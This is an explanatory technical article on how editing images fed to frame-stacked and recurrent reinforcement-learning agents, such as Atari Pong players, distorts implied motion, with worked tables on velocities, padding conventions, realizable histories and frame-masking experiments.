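# Editing Observations Without Breaking Motion: Temporal and Physical Consistency in Frame-Stacked and Recurrent Agents

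## How agents get motion from a sequence of frames

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its strategy is stored in the weights of a neural network and cannot simply be read from them, so researchers test trained agents by changing what the agents see. They move a ball or goal, or hide an opponent, and watch whether the behaviour changes. The results are easiest to interpret when a single picture contains the feature being tested. Motion is harder to test because most agents that work from images get it by comparing several recent pictures or by carrying a memory from one moment to the next. Editing one picture therefore changes the apparent motion as well.

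In a game like Pong, the agent moves a paddle at the right edge of the screen. Its input is a frame stack of the last four images, each 84 pixels wide. The ball is at horizontal pixel 30 in the oldest image, then at 32, 34 and 36, so it moves 2 pixels per decision step (one choice of action by the agent). To test whether the agent reacts to how near the ball is, a tester shifts the ball 20 pixels to the right in the newest frame, making the positions 30, 32, 34 and 56. The tester meant to change only the ball's position, but the edit also changes its apparent motion. The ball now moves 2 pixels in each of the first two steps and 22 pixels, about a quarter of the screen, in the third. If the paddle jerks, the agent may be reacting to the new position or the apparent speed, or the cause may be that no game in its training contained such a sequence.

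### Why one image is not enough

The state of an environment is everything about it that affects what happens after a given action. An observation is the part the agent receives. Much of the research on agents that play from images uses Atari 2600 games, run through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an interface to an emulator of the console. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) treat the console's 128 bytes of memory as the state and the screen image as an observation. The emulator is deterministic, so the same state and joystick input always lead to the same next state.

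A single screen leaves out part of the game's state. In Pong, for example, one screen shows the positions of the ball and paddles but not the ball's velocity (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*). The ball may be moving toward the agent's paddle or away from it, and the agent should move differently in each case.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) sets out the usual formalism. A Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, rewards, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function P, where P(x, a)(x′) is the probability of moving from state x to state x′ under action a. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a function O, where O(x, a)(ω) is the probability of observing ω when the agent takes action a in state x. The best policy in an MDP needs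 only the current state, but in a POMDP a policy that uses only the current observation is generally not optimal, and the agent has to estimate the state from the history. It can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, or it can act on a fixed length of recent history, as in frame stacking.

Sources differ on whether stacking removes partial observability or only reduces it. Hausknecht and Stone treat the Atari games they study as ordinary MDPs once the agent has the last four screens. Castro holds that the ALE is a POMDP and that stacking is one technique for coping with that. The difference matters little for the ball in Pong, since two clean images a known time apart are enough to give its velocity. But the agent gets that velocity only as a difference between images, so an edit to either image changes it.

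### From the console to the network

The standard input pipeline goes back to the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained on 49 Atari games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). The pipeline starts with raw frames, which the console draws at 60 per second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide.

With a frame skip of 4, the agent picks an action, and the emulator repeats it for four raw frames before giving the agent its next observation. Each decision step therefore lasts a fifteenth of a second. In the running example, 2 pixels per decision step on the 84-pixel image correspond to about 3.8 pixels on the console's own screen, or just under one per raw frame.

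The next step is to take the pixelwise maximum of two consecutive raw frames. The console could show only a limited number of moving objects at once, so some games draw an object only on even frames or only on odd ones. Keeping the brighter value of each pixel removes the resulting flicker. Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, uses the third and fourth raw frames of each group of four, and the first two never reach the agent. Taking the maximum also makes a bright ball moving on a dark background appear in both of its positions at once, so the ball in the running example looks about one raw pixel longer than the game drew it.

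Preprocessing then converts the image to grey and shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels. Mnih and colleagues take the maximum of each colour value across the two raw frames before converting to grey. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, from Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of training algorithms, uses the same order. Gymnasium by default fetches both raw frames in grey and then takes the maximum. The two orders usually give the same result, but a pixel that is red in one raw frame and green in the next comes out brighter when the maximum comes first. Anyone who redraws a frame by hand has to know which order the agent trained on. Resizing also scales widths by 0.525 and heights by 0.4, so a diagonal path has a different slope in the agent's image than on the screen.

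Last, the pipeline joins the four most recent processed images into one input. Each new image replaces the oldest, so each image stays in the stack for four decision steps. Over sixteen raw frames, the stack uses frames 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16. Mnih and colleagues formally define the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far, but their network gets only the four images and no actions.

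A plain stack of frames doesn't represent motion explicitly, so the network has to infer it from the differences between images. *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant, Flare, that encodes each frame separately and passes the policy both the encodings and the differences between successive encodings, which makes motion an explicit part of the policy's input.

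Some settings disturb the timing. According to Gymnasium's *Atari* page, the frame skip can be random within a range, in which case a ball moving at constant speed covers unequal distances between observations. With "sticky actions", the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose (25% of the time in the current version), so the agent's choices do not fully determine the paddle's path. A user can also apply frame skip twice by accident, once in the environment and once in the preprocessing, so that a decision step spans sixteen raw frames. Gymnasium's preprocessing code raises an error to prevent this.

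### What the stack holds when an episode starts

At the first decision step of an episode there is one image and there are four places to fill. Gymnasium's stacking code by default repeats the first image, and offers zeros or a custom image as options. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.stacked_observations* sets the whole stack to zeros and puts the first image in the newest place. For a ball that starts at pixel 30 and moves 2 pixels per decision step, the two conventions give these stacks, oldest image first:

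| Decision step | First image repeated | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | blank, blank, blank, 30 |
| 2 | 30, 30, 30, 32 | blank, blank, 30, 32 |
| 3 | 30, 30, 32, 34 | blank, 30, 32, 34 |
| 4 | 30, 32, 34, 36 | 30, 32, 34, 36 |

During training, agents see motionless or blank histories for three decision steps per episode. How often this happens in a game depends on when the library ends an episode. Castro notes that Stable-Baselines3 by default ends an episode whenever the player loses a life, while Gymnasium does not, so an agent trained with Stable-Baselines3 sees padded stacks several times in one game.

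The padding can also misrepresent motion in the game. To vary the starting position, both libraries by default run the emulator for 1 to 30 raw frames without input before the agent gets its first image. Those frames never enter the stack, so the repeated first image may show a ball standing still when it is already in flight.

Padding conventions also vary outside Atari, sometimes within one study. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) pads its stacks with zeros on most tasks and with the first frame on others, and one of its stacks is 160 frames long. A tester should check how the stacks were padded before claiming that an agent never saw a given history in training. An agent that has seen a motionless ball at the start of a game may still not have seen one in the middle of a rally.

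### Agents that carry a memory

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes frame stacking as the standard technique for partial observability, but notes that some tasks need a longer memory than a short window provides. The alternative is to compress the whole history into an internal state that the agent updates at every decision step.

A recurrent network can track motion by carrying a memory from frame to frame. If o(t) is the current image and h(t) the memory, the network computes h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t)) and chooses its action from h(t). Hausknecht and Stone built their Deep Recurrent Q-Network this way by replacing DQN's first fully connected layer with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer and feeding the network one 84 × 84 image per decision step. The layers that process the image cannot detect velocity from a single frame, so the recurrent layer has to infer it from successive frames.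 Each training update starts at a random point in an episode with the memory set to zero, so blank memories occur in the middle of games as well as at the start.

A world model is a network that learns to predict how the environment will change. An agent with a world model keeps a latent state, a compact internal description of the situation. At each decision step, it typically predicts the next latent state from the last one and the action just taken, then corrects the prediction with the new image. The Dreamer agents are the usual example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes them as learning latent dynamics and planning in imagination. A model that has tracked the ball to pixel 34 would predict roughly 36 for the next step. If the edited image shows the ball at 56, the corrected latent state has to place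 it somewhere between the two.

A tester can edit all four images in a frame stack. A recurrent agent's memory doesn't keep a list of past frames, so the tester can only change what the agent receives from then on. Information from earlier frames stays in the memory until later frames replace it.

### Editing the picture and editing the game

An observation edit changes the image or sensor values that the agent receives, but not the environment. In a well-known example, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) blurs a small region of the screen, runs the network on the result, and measures how much the policy's output changes. Repeating this across the image gives a map of the regions the policy depends on. Observation edits take little compute, and they work on recorded frames without access to the simulator.

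Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object that such edits bypass the process that turns a game state into pixels. They can therefore produce an image that the game would never draw, and the network's response to it may mean little. The paper also warns of "fat-hand" interventions, a causal modelling term for changes that are meant to affect one thing but also alter other relevant things. Its example is teleporting the agent to a new position, and a ball that jumps within a stack raises the same problem.

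A state edit changes the simulator's variables and lets the game render the later images. For *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote three Atari-like games so that a researcher can pause play, export the state, modify it and resume. For the original games, whose source code is not public, Blüml and colleagues overwrite the console's memory instead. In one of their Pong variants, the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball travels towards the agent, because the program keeps writing the paddle's previous height back into memory. This tests whether the agent has been inferring the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. A tester needs some knowledge of how a game works to edit its state. For example, Tosch and colleagues note that enemies in the Atari game Amidar appear to follow a fixed table of positions, so an enemy that a tester moves will jump back to the next position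 in the table.

State edits suit questions about what an agent pursues, because the agent's actions have real consequences. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent may train on levels where the coin is always at the far end, so collecting the coin and reaching the end look the same. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the two goals by placing the coin at random accessible locations at test time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines goal misgeneralisation as competent pursuit of an unintended goal on inputs unlike those in training.

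For the ball at 30, 32, 34 and 36, either kind of edit can produce the stack 30, 32, 34, 56. The results differ one decision step later. An observation edit to that single frame doesn't change the ball's real path, so the next stack is 32, 34, 56, 38. This assumes that the tester changed the image before it entered the stack. Gymnasium's stacking code returns a copy of its buffer, so a change to the returned stack is lost at the next step. Stable-Baselines3 returns the buffer itself, so a change made in place carries over.

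After a state edit, the ball continues from its new position and the stack is 32, 34, 56, 58. Every frame is now a correct picture of the game, and the game's record of the ball's speed never changed. But the jump from 34 to 56 stays in the stack for three decision steps, because editing the state doesn't change the frames the agent already has.

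## Working out what an edit implies about motion

Before running the agent, a tester can work out by hand what an edit implies about an object's motion. The tester lists the object's position in every frame of the stack, oldest first, and subtracts each position from the next. These first differences are the implied velocities, in pixels per decision step. Subtracting each velocity from the next gives the second differences, or accelerations. Four frames give three velocities and two accelerations along each axis. The tester then compares the velocities and accelerations with what the environment allows.

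Some agents receive these differences directly. When Shang and colleagues trained agents to control simulated bodies from joint positions alone, the agents learned poor policies or failed entirely. When the agents also received the three differences between the last four positions, they performed nearly as well as agents given true velocities on most tasks. Editing the newest position therefore also changes a velocity input for such an agent.

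### A 20-pixel shift, worked through

Without an edit, the ball in the running example continues from 36 to 38, 40, 42 and 44. The table shows what the agent sees after three kinds of 20-pixel shift to the right and after an edit that changes only the past.

| Edit | Decision step | Positions | Velocities | Accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 1 | 30, 32, 34, 56 | 2, 2, 22 | 0, 20 |
| | 2 | 32, 34, 56, 38 | 2, 22, −18 | 20, −40 |
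| | 3 | 34, 56, 38, 40 | 22, −18, 2 | −40, 20 |
| | 4 | 56, 38, 40, 42 | −18, 2, 2 | 20, 0 |
| Persistent | 1 | 30, 32, 34, 56 | 2, 2, 22 | 0, 20 |
| | 2 | 32, 34, 56, 58 | 2, 22, 2 | 20, −20 |
| | 3 | 34, 56, 58, 60 | 22, 2, 2 | −20, 0 |
| | 4 | 56, 58, 60, 62 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Whole-stack | 1 | 50, 52, 54, 56 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Past only | 1 | 42, 40, 38, 36 | −2, −2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Editing one frame affects four decisions, because the frame stays in the stack through step 4. At step 1 the ball appears to jump 22 pixels forward. At step 2 it appears to jump 18 pixels back, because the newest frame is genuine and the edited one is now second newest. All four stacks mix edited and genuine frames. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, assume that an attacker cannot reach frames the agent has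 already stored, so their attack perturbs only the current observation and also produces mixed stacks.

A persistent edit produces one leap and no return. It gives three mixed stacks, and from step 4 every frame in the stack carries the same shift, so the velocity is 2 again. For a stack of m frames, a one-off edit gives m mixed stacks, while a persistent edit gives m − 1 when it starts and another m − 1 when it ends. With m = 4, ten edited frames in a row give three mixed stacks, then seven clean ones, then three more mixed ones. An agent with a memory has no fixed step at which the edited frame drops out.

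Adding 20 to every position in the stack leaves the differences between frames unchanged, so the edit doesn't change the implied motion within that stack. If the tester changed only a copy of the stack, the agent next sees 32, 34, 36, 38. If the tester changed the buffer itself, the agent next sees 52, 54, 56, 38, the first of three stacks that mix edited and unedited frames. To keep the ball moving smoothly from its new position, the tester has to edit the buffer and also add 20 to the ball's position in every new frame.

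The past-only edit leaves the newest frame unchanged and reflects the older positions around it, so 34 becomes 38, 32 becomes 40 and 30 becomes 42. The ball is still at 36 but now appears to be moving left. This edit changes only the ball's velocity, the whole-stack edit changes only its position, and the one-off edit changes both.

Which frames to edit also depends on when the feature influenced the agent. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, distinguishes causes that sustain a car's current behavior from causes that triggered it earlier. A car that has just passed a green light will not respond to a change in that light, even though the light is the reason it entered the junction. The benchmark's question is therefore whether the car would have entered if the light had been red two seconds earlier. A tester who edited only the newest frame could wrongly conclude that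 the light had no influence.

### How a changed velocity could change an action

Suppose an agent moves its paddle to where it expects the ball to be five decision steps from now. It predicts that position as x + 5v, where x is the ball's current position and v is its estimated velocity. The prediction is 36 + 5 × 2 = 46 for the unedited stack and 56 + 5 × 2 = 66 after the whole-stack edit, a shift of 20 pixels.

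After the one-off edit, the predicted position depends on how the agent estimates velocity. If it uses the last difference, it predicts 56 + 5 × 22 = 166, about twice the width of the image. If it uses the mean of the three differences, the velocity is 26 ÷ 3, or about 8.7, and the prediction is about 99. These estimators are illustrations rather than measurements of any Pong agent, and a trained network may do something quite different.

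Both methods are simple baselines in research on predicting where pedestrians will walk. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues extrapolate from the last difference, which they note is sensitive to measurement noise because nothing filters it. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) includes a baseline that averages velocity over a sliding window. Schöller and colleagues also test a model that assumes constant acceleration over the last three positions, which would put the ball at 466 given 32, 34 and 56.

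The two velocity estimates also go wrong at different times as the one-off edit moves through the stack:

| Decision step | Positions | Prediction without the edit | From the last difference | From the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 32, 34, 56 | 46 | 166 | 99 |
| 2 | 32, 34, 56, 38 | 48 | −52 | 48 |
| 3 | 34, 56, 38, 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 56, 38, 40, 42 | 52 | 52 | 19 |

The mean difference depends only on the oldest and newest positions, so the edited frame has no effect while it is in the middle. Two agents that play identically on unedited frames could therefore react to the same edit at different steps, and a tester who recorded only the first action would miss the later errors.

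### What the environment allows

To judge whether an implied velocity is possible, a tester needs the rules of the game. In the version of Pong that *MotionJEPA* (2026) uses, the ball's horizontal speed rises with each hit, up to a maximum. After a point, the ball returns to the centre and moves towards the player who lost the point. On an 84-pixel image, this legitimate jump would end near pixel 42 and come with a change in the score. A jump from 34 to 56 in open play fits neither rule.

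The limits on motion depend on the game's version and settings. *JAXtari* (2026), a modifiable reimplementation of the Atari environment, has an option that makes movement in Pong linear, without acceleration, so a motion that is normal in the default game may be impossible in the modified one. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a Pong setup in which each action randomly lasts two, three or four raw frames. The ball in the running example moves half a pixel per raw frame, so at constant speed it would cover 1, 1.5 or 2 pixels per decision step in that setup.

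Rounding positions to the nearest pixel also causes small errors. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports that a slow ball in Pong can appear at the same pixels in two consecutive frames. The agent in that study received only the difference between frames, so the ball disappeared from its input. Rounding shifts each position by up to half a pixel, so an implied velocity can be off by up to 1 and an acceleration by up to 2, which is too little to explain accelerations of 20 or −40.

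The positions can come from the game's memory or from the images. *OCAtari* (2023), a tool that extracts objects from Atari games, has to correct for offsets that games add when they draw an object. A constant offset cancels when the tester subtracts one position from another, but it matters when the tester compares the ball's position in memory with the paddle's position in the image. The choice of frames to subtract also matters. *LICORICE* (2024) includes a prompt for estimating motion from four Pong frames, and it takes the ball's velocity from the first two. For positions 30, 32, 34 and 56, this gives a velocity of 2 and misses the edit.

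Where nobody has written down the rules, recorded data can supply approximate limits. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) altered vehicle trajectories to mislead models that predict where vehicles will go. They allowed only speeds, accelerations and jerks (changes in acceleration) within three standard deviations of the mean in their dataset. They also checked three unedited points on either side of the altered stretch. Calculating jerk takes four consecutive points, so three neighbours are just enough to catch every value the edit affects. Checking only the edited frames of a persistent edit would show a constant velocity of 2 and miss the jump at the start.

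### Realizable histories

Limits on speed and acceleration are only a partial test. The full requirement is that the environment could have produced the whole sequence. Write s(t) for the state, a(t) for the action and o(t) for the observation at decision step t, with w(t) for randomness in the game and e(t) for randomness in the observation. The environment follows two rules:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), w(t))

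o(t) = g(s(t), e(t))

A history o(1), a(1), o(2), …, a(n−1), o(n) is realizable if some permitted starting state s(1) and some permitted values of w and e produce exactly these observations under these actions.

Engineers use nearly the same definition to detect faults in machines. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (Harirchi, Yong and Ozay, 2017) defines a model's behaviour as the set of all input and output sequences of a given length that the model allows. If no combination of state and noise within the stated bounds can reproduce a recorded sequence, the sequence did not come from the model. The test needs these bounds because with unlimited noise every sequence would be realizable.

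In the running example, the positions 30, 32 and 34 imply a speed between 1.5 and 2.5 pixels per step, allowing for rounding. A ball in free flight could therefore reach pixel 37 at most in the next frame. No starting state produces the history 30, 32, 34, 56, so it is not realizable. The history 50, 52, 54, 56 is realizable if the rest of the picture is consistent with it, because a ball that starts at 50 with a velocity of 2 pixels per step would produce those positions.

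The function g has to include the whole input pipeline. For an agent whose stack starts with copies of the first image, the sequence 30, 30, 30, 32 is realizable at the second decision step of an episode but not in the middle of a rally.

The tester also has to decide which starting states to permit. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) modified the Atari game Amidar, in which the player colours in the lines of a grid, by filling in one line segment before play began. The game's rules can handle that state, but normal play never reaches it, so everything the agent saw was realizable only from the modified start. The trained agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. The definition of realizable used here permits any valid starting state, so a realizable history can still be unlike anything in training.

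A frame can look normal on its own and still not fit the frames before it. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of how to deceive agents, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) call an observation realistic if it is close to some state the game can reach, and history-aligned if it could come next given what the agent has recently seen. A frame with the ball at 56 is realistic, but after 30, 32, 34 it is not history-aligned. They also measure how far the agent's observations are from the true states. Counting only the ball's displacement, the one-off edit is closer to the true states than the whole-stack edit, at 20 pixels in total against 80, even though it is less consistent with the history.

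*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard, under which edited histories must also occur as often as they would without editing. In its example, an environment starts in state A a third of the time and in state B otherwise. An attacker who always swaps the two shows the agent only possible states, but A now appears two thirds of the time. The attacker can restore the original frequencies by always showing B in place of A, but showing A in place of B only half the time. A tester who moves the ball to the same place in every trial creates a similar imbalance, even if each history is realizable.

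### How edited histories fail

The easiest failure to spot is an impossible speed, such as the 22 pixels per step in the running example. The tester should first rule out legitimate jumps, such as a reset after a point or an object that leaves one side of the screen and re-enters on the other.

An object can also accelerate without a cause while its speed stays normal. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares pairs of simulations that share the same history until one component of one object's velocity changes. If a tester reversed one component of the Pong ball's velocity at pixel 36, the next stack would show the ball at 32, 34, 36 and 34. A speed of 2 is normal in either direction, but the ball has reversed without hitting anything.

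When an object appears or vanishes, its list of positions has a gap, and there is no velocity to calculate. Flicker can cause such gaps in raw frames, but the two-frame maximum removes flicker, so an object missing from a processed image must be missing for another reason, such as having left the screen.

Motion can also contradict the recorded actions. If the agent chose "up" for three decision steps but its paddle moves down in the images, the history is suspect. However, the actions from those three steps may not be enough to confirm a contradiction. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) reports that fully predicting the player's paddle in Atari Pong takes the last 18 actions. At one action per raw frame, that is four and a half decision steps, longer than the frame stack spans. Sticky actions add more uncertainty. Stable-Baselines3 applies them to each raw frame separately, so with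 a 25% chance of repetition, the old action has a 1 in 256 chance of lasting through all four raw frames of a decision step. One step of contrary movement is therefore unlikely but possible.

The last kind of failure occurs when the tester moves an object but leaves unchanged something that depends on it, such as its shadow, the score or a rebound. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the everyday parallel of an automated system that advises someone to get a master's degree without allowing for the years it takes. They add that existing methods for generating altered game states ignore time, so two states can look alike but be far apart in play. In the running example, the ball needs ten decision steps to get from 36 to 56. If the tester moves only the ball, both paddles stay where they were ten steps earlier. Another starting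 state may allow that combination, but this game would not have produced it.

These failures explain why a history can be unrealizable even when every speed in it is plausible. A velocity compares one object's positions in neighbouring frames, so it doesn't account for walls, other objects or actions. Suppose a ball bounces off the top wall, and its distances from the wall in four frames are 6, 3, 0 and 3 pixels. Moving the ball down by 10 pixels in every frame changes the distances to 16, 13, 10 and 13. The velocities are still −3, −3 and 3 pixels per frame, but the ball now reverses direction 10 pixels from the wall.

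A persistent edit can fail in the same way long after the mixed stacks are gone. Suppose the face of the agent's paddle is at pixel 74. The edited ball reaches it nine decision steps after the edit begins, when the real ball is only at pixel 54. The game registers no hit, so the agent sees the ball pass through its paddle at a steady 2 pixels per step and leave the screen with no point scored.

An edit can also imply abnormal motion while keeping acceleration within its normal range. The altered trajectories that Zhang and colleagues produced all met their limits, but their acceleration changed far more often than it does in normal driving, and its variance could be used to detect them.

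### Editing before or after the two-frame maximum

Because the two-frame maximum keeps the brighter value of each pixel, an edit to only one of the two raw frames can put two copies of an object into a single image. If the tester shifts a bright ball in the fourth raw frame but not the third, the ball appears at both 36 and 56. The list of positions then has two entries for one frame, and no single velocity fits them. Changing the ball's position in the game between the third and fourth raw frames has the same effect.

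Hiding a bright object in only one of the two raw frames has almost no effect, because the maximum restores it from the other. But if the tester shifts a dark object on a bright background by more than its own width in one raw frame, the object disappears, because the maximum keeps the bright background at both positions.

To move an object cleanly before the maximum is taken, the tester has to apply the same shift to both raw frames. A shift of 20 pixels in the agent's image corresponds to about 38 pixels on the console's screen. After the maximum, there is only one image to edit, but the ball's movement has slightly stretched it in that image. If the tester erases only the ball's normal width, a sliver stays behind at the old position, and a newly drawn ball of normal width looks narrower than any moving ball the agent saw in training.

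## Testing how a frame-stacked agent responds

Listing positions and subtracting them gives the motion that an edit implies, but the agent may not use that motion. If it ignores the older frames, the 22-pixel jump in the running example cannot affect it, and any response comes from the ball's new position. Before moving a ball or a goal, the tester should therefore disturb the older frames and record how the agent's output changes, to find out whether the agent uses motion and from which frames.

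### Ways to disturb a stack

The tester can mask a frame by hiding some or all of it, or freeze the stack by copying the newest frame into all four places. The tester can also copy one frame over its neighbour, swap two frames, or displace an object in one frame. The table shows these edits applied to a stack with the ball at 30, 32, 34 and 36. Its last two columns show where the two illustrative agents from the previous section would expect the ball in five decision steps.

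| Disturbance | Positions | Velocities | From the last difference | From the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 32, 34, 36 | 2, 2, 2 | 46 | 46 |
| Mask the second-newest frame | 30, 32, none, 36 | 2, none, none | undefined | 46 |
| Freeze on the newest frame | 36, 36, 36, 36 | 0, 0, 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Repeat the second-oldest frame | 30, 32, 32, 36 | 2, 0, 4 | 56 | 46 |
| Swap the middle frames | 30, 34, 32, 36 | 4, −2, 4 | 56 | 46 |
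| Shift the ball by 20 in the second-newest frame | 30, 32, 54, 36 | 2, 22, −18 | −54 | 46 |
| Shift the ball by 20 in the oldest frame | 50, 32, 34, 36 | −18, 2, 2 | 46 | 13 |

None of these disturbances changes the newest frame, so the ball's current position is always correct. An agent that uses only the newest frame would give the same output in every row, so any change in output must come from the older frames. However, an unchanged output in a single test doesn't show that an agent ignores motion. The agent that averages its velocities uses motion but responds only to freezing and to a change in the oldest frame, so a test that disturbed only the middle frames would wrongly suggest that it ignores motion.

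Each disturbance removes some information and adds some false motion. Masking removes the ball's position at one moment, along with the velocities just before and after it. Nothing in the input marks the position as missing, so the ball appears to vanish and come back. Blacking out the whole frame also removes the paddles and the score. Agents trained with zero padding have seen blank frames in the oldest positions in the stack at the start of each episode, but never between two game frames.

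A frozen stack shows a ball at rest, so it still contains information about the ball's speed. An agent that reads the stack correctly will act as if the ball had stopped at pixel 36. With Gymnasium's default padding, agents have seen such stacks at the first decision step of an episode.

Repeating a frame imitates a dropped image, so the ball pauses and then moves at twice its normal speed. Swapping two frames keeps all four images and changes only their order, but it makes the ball step backward. Both edits also change the apparent motion of everything else on the screen. Displacement affects only the chosen object, and the tester can start with a small shift. Moving the ball by one pixel in the second-newest frame gives velocities of 2, 3 and 1 pixels per frame, which rounding alone could produce.

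### Recording the response

The agent's action probabilities give more detail than its chosen action. Suppose an agent gives "up" a probability of 0.8, "down" 0.1 and "stay" 0.1, and freezing the stack changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. "Up" is still the most likely action, so a record of the top choice would show no effect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is zero when the two sets are identical. Here it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.24.

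Many agents also estimate value, the future reward they expect. A disturbance can change the value without changing the action, for example by making every option look worse. A DQN agent outputs a Q-value for each action, which combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, recommend measuring these separately. They use both the Q-value and the advantage, which is the Q-value of the chosen action minus the mean over all actions. Raw Q-values are also hard to compare across states, since their Pac-Man agent gave values around 1 in some and around 50 in others.

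The measure used in a test can determine whether the results reflect the agent's decisions. Huber and colleagues examined a method that adds up squared changes across all of a network's outputs. Replacing the output layer's weights with random ones changed the method's results little, even though that layer affects the action most directly. Scoring only the chosen action made the results depend much more on the trained weights.

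Return, the total reward over an episode, shows whether a disturbance affects how well the agent plays. To measure it, the tester usually has to disturb the same place in the stack for the whole episode. Each image passes through all four places, so an image hidden in the newest place becomes visible one decision step later. Hiding the newest place therefore works like a delay of one decision step, and hiding the two newest works like a delay of two.

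### How a network compares frames

Most networks that play from stacked images combine the frames in their first layer, an arrangement called early fusion. This layer is convolutional, meaning that it slides small filters across the image. Each filter has separate weights for each frame. If x1 to x4 are the pixel values under the filter, oldest frame first, and w1 to w4 are the matching weights, the filter computes

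w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4

where each product is a sum over the pixels under the filter. Suppose training makes w3 equal to −w4 and the other two weights zero. The result is then w4·(x4 − x3), the difference between the two newest frames. A still background cancels out, and a moving ball leaves a positive trace where it arrived and a negative one where it left.

The network can compute differences between frames, but its architecture doesn't require it to. As *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024) points out, an ordinary convolution treats stacked frames as densely connected channels of a single image, with no built-in assumption about time. The order of the frames matters only through the weights the network has learned for each position in the stack.

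Inspecting those weights is a quick check to run before disturbing any frames. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the size of first-layer weights on present and past frames. In agents trained by gradient descent, the usual method, filters commonly had a similar pattern for every frame, with weaker weights on past frames. A filter like that produces a fading trail instead of the difference between frames, and the trail still shows which way the ball is going. Agents trained by evolutionary methods, which keep and vary the best of many networks, showed no clear preference for any frame. Small weights only hint that a frame matters less to the agent, because later layers can amplify a weak signal.

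Filter size also affects how a network responds to an impossible jump. The DQN network that Such and colleagues used has first-layer filters 8 pixels wide. One filter can cover a ball's move from 34 to 36, but not a jump from 34 to 56. With DQN's usual filter spacing, a second-layer unit covers 20 pixels of the image and a third-layer unit covers 36. The first two layers can therefore register only a ball disappearing in one place and a ball appearing in another. The third is the first convolutional layer that could link the two positions as one fast movement.

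### Hiding frames from a trained agent

In *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Shi, Huang and colleagues tested Atari agents by masking parts of chosen frames. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that produces action probabilities and a value estimate. The agents received the last four frames as a stack, and their networks also contained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a form of memory. The researchers kept the agents unchanged during the test and measured average return.

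In the table, place 4 holds the newest frame. The middle column shows what the unmasked frames provide if the mask stays on for the whole episode.

| Masked places | What the other frames provide | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | Current positions and motion | No obvious drop |
| 4 | Positions and motion, one step late | Larger drop than for any single older frame |
| 3 and 4 | Positions and motion, two steps late | Obvious drop, no collapse |
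| 1, 2 and 3 | Current positions only | No dramatic collapse |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Positions only, three steps late | Near collapse |
| All four | No complete frame | Near collapse |

Losing one older frame reduces performance only slightly because the other three still show where the ball was and how fast it moved. Shi and colleagues conclude that both the newest frame and the link between frames matter, and that losing both causes a collapse. Delay explains part of this pattern, because an agent without the last three frames has no information about motion and also acts on positions three decision steps old.

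The row with places 1, 2 and 3 masked is hard to interpret because the GRU still receives a new current frame at every step and could recover some motion from that sequence. A frame-stacked agent without recurrent memory might do much worse under the same mask.

Another objection is that the masks hid background as well as moving objects. Shi and colleagues reply that losing background does no harm, because their agents scored at least as well when shown only the features that mattered for their decisions. That result supports their reading, but it comes from masks trained to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. A mask placed by hand can add edges and gaps that the trained masks don't.

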